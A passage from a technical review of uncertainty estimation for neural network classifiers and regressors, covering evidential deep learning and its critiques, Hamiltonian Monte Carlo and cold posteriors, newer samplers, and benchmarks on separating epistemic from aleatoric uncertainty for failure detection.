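The evidential network can stop learning from some training examples. If all the outputs for an example are negative, the ReLU sets the evidence to zero and has zero slope there, so the example no longer changes the weights. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show that smoother functions have a similar problem, because their slopes approach zero as the evidence does. With the ReLU and the squared-error loss, their evidential network was about 36 percent accurate on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below a softmax network.

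Such a loss of accuracy matters more for silent failures than any improvement in the uncertainty score. By the earlier formula, a classifier with 36 percent accuracy has an AUGRC of 0.205 even with a perfect detector, compared with 0.125 for a classifier with 75 percent accuracy and random uncertainty scores.

Pandey and colleagues add a loss term that rewards evidence for the correct class, so the network keeps learning from examples with little evidence. They find that an exponential function gives stronger learning signals on these examples than other commonly used functions. These changes address training and accuracy, not the meaning of a trained network's evidence, which is the subject of the critiques below.

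### Posterior Networks

A network that outputs evidence directly can return any value on inputs far from the training data, because no training example constrains it there. Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, calculate the evidence from densities instead. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, describe the calculation, which has three steps:

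1. A network turns the input into features $\phi(x)$.
2. For each class, a normalizing flow, which is a flexible density model, estimates how densely that class's training examples occupy this part of feature space.
3. The evidence for the class is this density multiplied by its number of training examples, $N_k$:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\,p(\phi(x)\mid k)$$

For a class with 5,000 training examples, a density of 0.01 gives evidence of 50 and a density of 0.00001 gives 0.05. Far from all the training features, the densities approach zero and the vacuity approaches 1. The method is similar to DDU, except that its densities also determine the class probabilities. The training loss is the expected log loss minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularizer.

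Posterior Networks are still vulnerable to feature collapse. Shen and colleagues found that Posterior Networks had no clear advantage on real images over networks that output the evidence directly. They also found that the density models can work poorly even with a moderate number of features.

Prior Networks, an earlier alternative, are trained to return a flat Dirichlet distribution on OOD examples. They therefore need OOD examples during training, and Shen and colleagues found that the method's results depended heavily on the network's architecture.

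### Evidential regression

For numerical targets, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a network with four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These are the parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, a second-order distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

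The parameter $\nu$ acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean, so a larger $\nu$ means less epistemic uncertainty.

The loss has two parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the true value $y$ under a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails and results from averaging over the second-order distribution. The second is $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which penalises evidence in proportion to the error. On nine regression data sets, the method's log-likelihood was the best or statistically tied for the best when compared with dropout and ensembles. The method took about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction, while five dropout passes or an ensemble of five networks took about 3 to 4 milliseconds.

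Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the data cannot determine all four outputs. The Student-t distribution has only three parameters, so different combinations of the outputs give exactly the same predictions. Here are two of them, both with the same $\gamma$:

| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
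|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Both rows fit any data set equally well, but their aleatoric and epistemic values are swapped. The regularizer favours the second row regardless of the data because that row has less evidence. In principle, training could push $\nu$ to zero without worsening the fit.

In practice, training ends before that happens, and Meinert and colleagues found that the final value of $\nu$ depends mostly on the first passes through the data. The regularizer reduces $\nu$ quickly where the network's early errors are large, so the epistemic score reflects how fast the network learned each part of the function. When they trained 50 networks on points with a noise standard deviation of 3, the predicted aleatoric value peaked at about 0.7, while the width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3.

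They therefore recommend this width as the aleatoric measure and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as the epistemic one. They call the method a heuristic whose epistemic values are informative only relative to each other. Noisy regions also have large errors, which lower $\nu$, so the epistemic score includes some aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing the error in the regularizer by the width reduces this effect.

The total variance is not ambiguous in this way, because it is the variance of the Student-t distribution that the network fits to the data. An operator can use the total to find predictions with large errors and ignore the split.

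### What labels can teach

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a classifier's training data lack the samples needed to learn a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. Labels are sampled from the class probabilities at an input, so a network can estimate those probabilities from enough labels. To learn a second-order distribution in the same way, it would need samples of probability vectors. No data set can contain these, because the true vector at a given input is fixed. The second-order distribution describes what the learner knows about that vector, which is not a property of the data.

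A year later, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could still reward an honest report. For ordinary probabilities, log loss does so, because a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting what they believe. Their definition of a second-order loss leads to an obstacle in four steps:

1. The loss depends only on the reported distribution and on the label that occurs.
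2. The learner's probability for each label is the average of that label's probability under the learner's second-order belief.
3. Two beliefs with the same average therefore give every possible report the same expected loss.
4. No loss can make the honest report the only best one for both beliefs.

For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who has no idea how biased it is both give heads a probability of 0.5, so the same reports minimise their expected loss.

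The losses in use show what happens instead. Suppose that a coin lands heads in three quarters of its tosses and that the learner reports a distribution over the probability of heads. The standard deviation of that distribution should fall as the number of tosses grows:

| Method | 3 heads in 4 tosses | 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior with a flat prior | 0.18 | 0.007 |
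| Expected log loss, no regularizer | 0 | 0 |
| Expected log loss with an entropy regularizer, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Without a regularizer, any spread around the average raises the expected loss, so reporting complete certainty minimizes that loss after any number of tosses. Adding a regularizer makes the spread depend on $\lambda$. The evidential loss applies the regularizer to every training example, so its influence does not shrink as the data grow, unlike that of a Bayesian prior, which counts only once.

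The simulation in the 2022 paper does not show this constant spread. For a fair coin and $\lambda = 0.1$, the entropy of the reported distribution fell from 6.5 bits after 100 tosses to 4.9 after 1,000, as one would expect if the regularizer counted once for the whole data set. The entropy still depended on $\lambda$ and was 8.2 bits after 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$.

Shen and colleagues point out that two proofs in the 2022 paper treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, when for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. After this correction, the claim that a small $\lambda$ leads to improper behaviour no longer follows. The other claim, that the uncertainty fails to vanish when $\lambda$ is large, still holds, and Shen and colleagues prove it for every positive $\lambda$. They also note that the 2023 result covers only losses that compare a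 prediction with labels, so a network can still learn a second-order distribution if it is given one as a target, for example by an ensemble.

### A target set by the regularizer

Shen and colleagues derive exactly what several of these methods learn. With the expected log loss, a flat prior, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best parameters for an input are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

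where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. If $\lambda = 1/90$, a clear image of one class gets evidence of 90, and an image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets 45 on each. These are the first two rows of the ten-class example. The total evidence is always $1/\lambda$, so someone chose it before training began.

The formula covers Posterior Networks and several related methods. It does not exactly describe the 2018 loss, which uses squared error and removes the correct class's evidence before applying the regularizer.

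When Shen and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large samples of real images, test accuracy rose but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with $\lambda$, although the noise in the data did not change. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10, which suggests that these networks detect OOD inputs by producing a very large total on familiar inputs and a smaller one on unfamiliar ones. An energy-based OOD detector does nearly the same with an ordinary classifier, using the sum of the exponentials of its logits as the total.

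*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) compares evidential networks with a frequentist reference, the spread of an ordinary network's predictions across new training sets, estimated in a simulation with 100 such sets. Evidential networks trained on the expected loss without a regularizer gave epistemic uncertainty estimates close to zero. Adding a regularizer widened their intervals, but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Trying several values of the regularizer's weight $\lambda$ did not remove the difference.

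Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as setting an uncertainty budget. The value of $\lambda$ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples, and training only determines how that total is divided among them. A score of 0.2 has no meaning by itself, but an input that scores 0.4 may still deserve more suspicion than one that scores 0.2.

### Consequences for finding errors

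Failure detection uses only the order of the scores, so their dependence on $\lambda$ mainly makes them harder to interpret. This matters to someone who wants to know how much a prediction might change with more data, or to compare the scores of two networks. For failure detection, the operator must choose the threshold again after retraining with a different $\lambda$.

The fixed total evidence is more serious, because it affects how inputs are ranked by uncertainty. At the optimum that Shen and colleagues derive, vacuity is the same for every familiar input, so its failure AUROC on ordinary test images would be 0.5, even if it detected unfamiliar images perfectly. Real networks do not reach this optimum exactly, so their vacuity may still carry some information about errors, but the loss does not optimize for this. The target is also the same for common and rare types of lesion, although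 a network is more likely to misclassify the rare ones.

The average probabilities are safer because, at the same optimum, the largest one rises with the true probability of the predicted class, so it ranks familiar inputs in the best possible order. Softmax confidence from a network trained with ordinary log loss has the same property under the same ideal conditions, so any advantage of the evidential network must come from how it behaves with limited data or on unfamiliar inputs. Only experiments can show that behavior, and the results of later benchmarks conflict.

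Shen and colleagues used total uncertainty to detect errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best results came mostly from distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the second-order distribution of several others. Their own version trains those networks on different random subsets of the data, so their disagreement shrinks as the data set grows. Distillation still needs only a single pass at test time, but it requires training an ensemble first. The distilled network also learns any confident errors that the whole ensemble shares.

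## Whether more exact Bayesian inference finds more errors

Most of the estimators above approximate the posterior crudely. Deep ensembles represent a few of its peaks, the Laplace approximation covers the area around one peak, and dropout and mean-field methods restrict the shape of the distribution. If epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions under the posterior, a more exact approximation should detect errors better.

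The link Paplhám and colleagues found between mutual information and regret assumes an exact Bayesian model, so it supports the hypothesis that more exact inference finds more errors. But such a model computes its expected regret under its own posterior, which depends on the prior and the network design. If either is wrong, the expected regret can be wrong even when inference is exact.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

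Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior by simulating a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape. The ball's position is the network's weights, and the height of the landscape is the training loss, including the penalty from the prior. Each round starts with a random push. The computer then follows the ball for thousands of small steps, computing the slope of the loss over the whole training set at each one. At the end of the round, the algorithm accepts the new weights as a sample or keeps the old ones, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. In a long enough run, the share of samples from each region of weights matches the region's posterior probability. HMC does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian or that the weights are independent, so researchers use it as a reference for methods that need less computation.

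Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on modern networks using 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, they ran three separate simulations (chains) of a 20-layer network. Each chain produced 290 samples, of which they discarded the first 50, and each sample took 70,248 steps. Together, the chains made about 61 million passes through the training data. If training one network takes 300 passes, the same computation would train about 200,000 networks.

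Even this simulation did not reproduce the posterior perfectly. One chain and the average of the other two predicted the same class for 94.0 percent of test images, so some of the difference between HMC and other methods is noise in HMC. The distributions of some weights also differed clearly between chains. Jordahn and colleagues note that later researchers questioned whether the chains explored the whole posterior.

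### Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images

HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but much less accurate on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Same class as HMC, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (between chains) | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
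| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that need less computation than HMC because they estimate the gradient from small batches of data. The cyclical version of SGHMC, which alternates between large and small steps, matched HMC's predictions most closely on ordinary images, but SGLD was more accurate on corrupted ones. The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than the mean-field method was, although the mean-field method has a more explicit Bayesian derivation.

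The earlier formula for AUGRC shows how much these accuracies affect silent failures. If HMC and the ensemble both had a failure AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary images, their AUGRC values would be 0.0147 and 0.0168, so HMC would accept about 13 percent fewer errors on average. On corrupted images, if the ensemble's failure AUROC were 0.85, HMC would need about 0.95 to match its AUGRC.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also tested OOD detection, using the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. HMC distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, HMC reached 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. Averaging over a better posterior therefore improved detection slightly, but the Mahalanobis distance, which needs the features of only one trained network, did better on both tasks, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.991.

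### Weights that the training data never test

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the poor accuracy on corrupted images. In a common dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their input values are always zero. The first-layer weights for these pixels therefore have no effect on the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. As a result, each HMC sample contains random weights for the corner pixels.

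These weights have no effect unless a test image has nonzero pixels in the corners. Suppose there are 100 corner pixels, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, and noise raises each pixel to 0.1. The noise then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ to the input of every hidden unit. Averaging over many samples of the weights does not remove the effect, because ReLU units output 0 for negative inputs. If a unit's input should be 0 but is +1 in one sample and −1 in another, its outputs are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5 instead of 0.

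Ordinary training avoids this problem because the penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a single ordinary network was 69 percent accurate, compared with 44 percent for HMC.

The same argument applies to any fixed linear relationship between inputs, so it can apply to CIFAR-10 photographs even though none of their pixels are always black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the training data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution and affects the output when noise makes the pixels unequal. This fits the results for a small CIFAR-10 network, where HMC was less accurate than a single ordinary network on every type of added noise.

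The random weights could be useful for a failure detector. Because they differ between samples, the samples should disagree more when something new appears in the corners, and that disagreement could serve as a warning. The members of an ordinary ensemble all have weights near zero there, so whatever appears has little effect on their predictions. If a dangerous lesion were visible only in a part of the image that was always black in training, the ensemble would give no warning. However, disagreement between the samples might rise on every noisy image, whether or not the prediction is correct, and then it would not help find errors. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared accuracy, which cannot show whether disagreement rises more on wrong predictions than on correct ones.

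The proposed remedy changes the prior but not the inference method. The new prior gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training images do not vary. It improved accuracy on shifted data, which is good evidence that the original prior was at fault. The new prior also makes the Bayesian network behave more like an ordinary one, including its tendency to ignore inputs that did not vary in training.

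### Cold posteriors

Bayesian networks sometimes predict better when their posterior is sharper than Bayes' rule says it should be. The sharpened distribution is

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the posterior temperature. $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and $T<1$ gives a cold posterior, which puts more probability on the best-fitting weights. If two sets of weights have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$, they have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at $T=0.1$.

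Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks at $T=1$ did worse than a single ordinary network, and that lowering the temperature helped a great deal. This counts against the hypothesis that more exact inference is better, since a cold posterior deliberately departs from the exact one. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did not find the effect with HMC. On film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. They attribute the earlier result largely to data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the images. The altered copies provide extra evidence that the usual formula for the posterior does not count, and lowering the temperature compensates for this.

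Other causes can produce the same effect. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison points to how curators select images for benchmark data sets. If they keep an image only when three annotators independently choose the same label, that label carries as much evidence as three ordinary labels. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, which makes the posterior sharper. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect separately with artificial curation, data augmentation and bad priors, but did not find it in a real curated data set. It concludes that no single fix is likely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews the explanations and traces them all to underfitting or to overestimating the noise in the training labels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic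 Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect cannot occur without underfitting.

All of these explanations except sampler errors concern the model, so they do not show that accurate inference is harmful when the model is right. Still, they mean that an operator cannot assume $T=1$ is best for a given network and data set.

Cooling can also hide errors. Suppose the two sets of weights above disagree about a lesion: the first gives "benign" a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01. At $T=1$, the average probability of "benign" is 0.60, so a system that flags predictions with confidence below 0.9 flags this one. At $T=0.1$, the average is 0.97, and the system accepts the prediction. If the lesion is malignant, the system now misses an error it would have flagged without cooling. An operator who tunes $T$ to improve average log loss may not notice, because cooling also raises confidence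 in many correct predictions.

### Adding local detail to an ensemble

HMC takes too much compute for most users, so a more practical test is to add a distribution around each member of a deep ensemble. As described earlier, Jordahn and colleagues found that a last-layer Laplace approximation helped single networks but made ensembles of 20 worse. They found the same pattern with two other approximations. One, SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through. The other uses a normalizing flow to reshape the last-layer Gaussian so that it fits the posterior more closely.

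The table gives each method's average rank by log-likelihood on ordinary test data, where 1 is best:

| Distribution around each network | Single network | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| None, but weights averaged over further training | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with a normalizing flow | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The normalizing flow comes closest to a direct test of exactness, because it approximates the posterior over the same last-layer weights more accurately than the plain Laplace approximation does. It detected errors better than the plain Laplace approximation in single networks but slightly worse in ensembles of 20.

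Jordahn and colleagues ruled out a shortage of samples as the cause, because performance stopped improving at about 200. Giving better-performing members more weight did not help either, because the best weights were almost equal. But none of these methods is close to exact inference. SWAG assumes a Gaussian posterior, and the other two ignore uncertainty in all but the last layer. The results show that adding some local detail can hurt a large ensemble's predictions, but they don't show that using the full posterior would.

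Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared HMC with mean-field inference in networks trained on 500 noisy simulated points from a curve with one input. With one hidden layer, HMC's average prediction was closer to the true curve at every width, but its uncertainty intervals were too narrow. The intervals from mean-field networks with ReLU units contained the curve more often, and those networks trained faster. Outside the training range, the intervals from wide HMC networks almost never contained the true value.

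Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC may not have explored the posterior fully, in which case the experiment tested an inexact sampler. The prior may also have contributed, because it gave the noise a typical scale of 0.001, while the simulated noise had a scale of 0.25. Assuming so little noise gives each training point too much weight, so even the exact posterior would tend to be too narrow.

### Faster samplers

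Recent samplers start from trained networks, so they need far less computation than HMC from a random start. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) first trains a deep ensemble and then runs a sampler from each member. The sampler simulates a moving particle, as HMC does, but keeps the particle's speed constant and leaves out the step that accepts or rejects each sample. Leaving out that step saves time but introduces a small bias. Every chain takes 60,000 steps, so the running time is easy to predict.

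On a bicycle rental data set, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and sampling took another 5.4. A similar method based on a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 48 minutes. On small images of clothing, a network with about 62,000 weights reached 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.8 percent for the plain ensemble. The log-likelihood improved slightly, from −0.227 to −0.216.

That sampler still needs the whole training set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to small batches, which let them sample networks with 11 and 22 million weights. They call the main version pSMILE. Their results include AURC, so they bear on error detection more directly than log-likelihood does:

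| Method | CIFAR-10 error rate | CIFAR-10 AURC | Imagenette error rate | Imagenette AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10.1% | 0.0161 | 23.1% | 0.0645 |
| SGLD, cyclical | 8.6% | 0.0111 | 23.6% | 0.0691 |
| SGHMC | 9.0% | 0.0127 | 24.2% | 0.0758 |
| pSMILE | 8.7% | 0.0113 | 22.7% | 0.0589 |

Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes. The AURC values reported by Sommer, Diao and colleagues behave like areas under the risk-coverage curve, although they spell out AURC as the area under the "reliability" curve and describe it as a measure of calibration. In one failed run, the network had an error rate of 90 percent and an AURC of 0.88, close to the area of 0.90 expected under the risk-coverage curve if those predictions were ranked at random.

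On CIFAR-10, all the samplers had a lower AURC than the ensemble, and fewer errors explain only part of the difference. pSMILE made 14 percent fewer errors than the ensemble, but its AURC was 30 percent lower. By a rough calculation, its AURC would have been about 0.013 instead of 0.0113 if it had ranked its predictions only as well as the ensemble did. The rest of the gain would come from better ranking, perhaps of only a few very confident errors, which count most in AURC.

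The Imagenette results are less encouraging. Two of the three samplers had a higher AURC than the plain ensemble, and pSMILE's advantage depended on its step size. The table shows its result with the best of four step sizes. With the two smaller step sizes, its AURC was 0.0628 and 0.0635, close to the ensemble's 0.0645, and with the largest it was 0.0930.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a better posterior. On CIFAR-10, the samplers averaged 800 sets of weights from eight chains, while the ensemble averaged eight networks, and sampling roughly doubled the training time. A fair test would give the ensemble the same extra training or more members. All the samplers use noisy gradients and have some bias, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues warn that a high log-likelihood does not prove that a sampler has matched the posterior.

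### Errors that an exact posterior keeps

An exact posterior can assign low epistemic uncertainty to a wrong prediction. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar malignant lesions, 95 of which annotators labelled benign. A Bayesian model with a flat prior estimates the probability of "benign" at 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 10,000 such lesions at the same error rate, the estimate is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.002. More data reduce the uncertainty without correcting the annotators' mistake, and better inference only calculates that uncertainty more precisely. The same applies to a spurious feature, such as a ruler in the image, if every network that fits the data well relies on it.

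Exact inference also cannot remove errors on ambiguous inputs, and a single network can already flag those if it has learned the right probabilities. A better posterior therefore helps only with errors caused by a lack of data. The share of such errors depends on the task and may be small on a benchmark with many examples of each class.

The prior also limits what more exact inference can achieve. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) states that the prior is always misspecified. This may matter little on ordinary inputs. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried three types of prior on film reviews, accuracy stayed between 86.3 and 86.9 percent, and they concluded that the network's architecture matters more than the prior. But the corner-pixel example shows that a prior that is harmless on ordinary inputs can still determine the predictions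 on unfamiliar ones, where an epistemic score matters most.

The architecture also affects which uncertainty score is informative. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, used ensembles to compare three architectures on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with and without noise. Accuracy depended mainly on total uncertainty in a simple fully connected network, and about equally on total uncertainty and mutual information in a convolutional network. In an attention-based network, accuracy rose as mutual information fell, but it varied little with total uncertainty among inputs with the same mutual information. Computing a more exact posterior for one of these architectures would therefore not show which score to use for another.

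The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to measure HMC's failure AUROC. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues mainly report accuracy, log-likelihood, calibration and OOD detection, none of which shows how well HMC's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct predictions. They planned to publish their samples, which would let others run this test without repeating the simulation. HMC made about 1,000 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, enough to estimate a failure AUROC near 0.90 to within about 0.013. The test should compare HMC with an ensemble of similar accuracy and score both by softmax confidence and by mutual information. It should also include corrupted images, where HMC makes more errors but its samples may disagree more.

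## Whether the estimators separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

Most of the estimators described so far can return both an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty estimate for each input. Having both is useful only if they rank inputs differently, and several researchers argue that in practice the two rankings are nearly the same.

### Correlated estimates

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. Twelve of them produce a second-order distribution, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks. For each of the twelve, they split total uncertainty into mean entropy and mutual information and computed the rank correlation between the two across test images, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to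 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had a correlation of at least 0.93.

Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used test images labelled by several people. They took the entropy of these labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and correlated it with the spread of each model's sampled predictions. This correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, so they attribute the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the formulas used to compute them.

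This ceiling is uncertain because it is based on comparing true aleatoric values with estimated epistemic ones. Estimation errors usually weaken correlations, so the correlation between the true quantities could be higher. Many images also have tied label entropies, which lowers the highest correlation that any score can reach.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted images and had no relation to human disagreement. However, it was the only method trained to detect corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage vanished at the next level of corruption. A low correlation alone also doesn't show that two scores separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since a random score would have a low correlation too.

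Arithmetic probably explains part of the high correlations between the two components. Neither can exceed total uncertainty, so both must be low wherever the total is low. This makes their rankings more similar, whatever causes the uncertainty.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information itself as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that such a measure should have, including that it be highest when the learner knows nothing. Two beliefs about the probability that a lesion is malignant show how mutual information fails this requirement. All values are in bits.

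| Belief about the probability | Total uncertainty | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, both equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The belief in the top row usually represents complete ignorance, but it has lower mutual information than the belief in the bottom row, where the learner already knows that the image determines the diagnosis. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. It also depends on where a belief lies, not only on its width. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.04 bits, while an equally wide one from 0 to 0.4 has 0.07 bits.

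They also doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any training, a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the labels are very noisy. The difference is then at best a lower bound on the true noise.

They found similar problems in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, even though more data does not make the images less ambiguous. In another test, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them nearly square shapes. The estimated uncertainty was mostly aleatoric for a deep ensemble, as expected for a borderline case, but mostly epistemic for the Laplace approximation.

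The comparison in the table is a weaker objection to using mutual information to find errors than it seems. With either belief, the learner's prediction is wrong half the time. Learning the true probability would reduce the error rate to 25 percent on average in the top row and to zero in the bottom row. Mutual information is higher in the bottom row, where more of the errors are avoidable, so it is a reasonable measure of how much error better knowledge would remove, even though it measures ignorance poorly.

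### Why correlation is weak evidence

Good estimates should be correlated if the true quantities are. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, make this reply to Mucsányi and colleagues and propose two requirements instead:

- **Consistency:** the aleatoric estimate rises with true aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic estimate rises with true epistemic uncertainty.
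- **Orthogonality:** neither estimate follows the other kind of uncertainty, unless the two true quantities are themselves correlated.

Consistency is not enough to show that an estimator separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because an estimator that gave total uncertainty as both estimates would also be consistent. But de Jong and colleagues show only that the two estimates can be highly correlated even when an estimator separates the two uncertainties. Whether a correlation of 0.93 is too high depends on how strongly the true uncertainties are correlated.

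Paplhám and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and found a correlation of 0.87. Mucsányi and colleagues had earlier found 0.39 using the same labels. The two papers define epistemic uncertainty differently. The 0.39 figure uses only the spread of a model's predictions, while the 0.87 figure uses regret, which includes mistakes that all the sampled predictions share. The estimates on CIFAR-10 are far too correlated if the target is 0.39, but only slightly too correlated if it is 0.87.

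The figure of 0.87 also depends on how the networks were trained. CIFAR-10 has one label per training image, which encourages a network to be confident even on ambiguous images. Suppose 70 percent of people call an image a cat and 30 percent a dog, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. Its regret under log loss is 0.78 nats, which is large even though it chose the right class. Such overconfidence creates high regret on the images with high aleatoric uncertainty.

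### Changing one cause at a time

The true uncertainties of a real data set are unknown, but an experimenter can change one of them and watch the estimates. De Jong and colleagues run two experiments:

1. They train on 1 to 100 percent of the data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data set grows, and aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same.
2. They shuffle the labels of 0 to 100 percent of the training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise, and epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly the same.

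In each experiment, the fall in accuracy stands in for the rise in the true uncertainty. With $u_a$ and $u_e$ for the two estimates, $U_a$ and $U_e$ for the true quantities and $\rho$ for correlation, they combine the results into an Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

$$\text{UDE}=\tfrac14\big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\big)$$

Lower scores are better. Using total uncertainty as both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate would score 0.5 if it followed both causes perfectly. Two estimates that followed neither cause would also score 0.5.

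For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the error was 0.248. Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, passed both tests because it followed the size of the data set closely and had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. Mean entropy, the aleatoric estimate, failed because it followed the size of the data set almost as closely (0.947) as label noise. The epistemic estimate can therefore work even when the aleatoric one does not.

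Pretraining made the separation much worse. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining may have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from pretrained networks. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, since Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and still found correlations of at least 0.93 for most methods.

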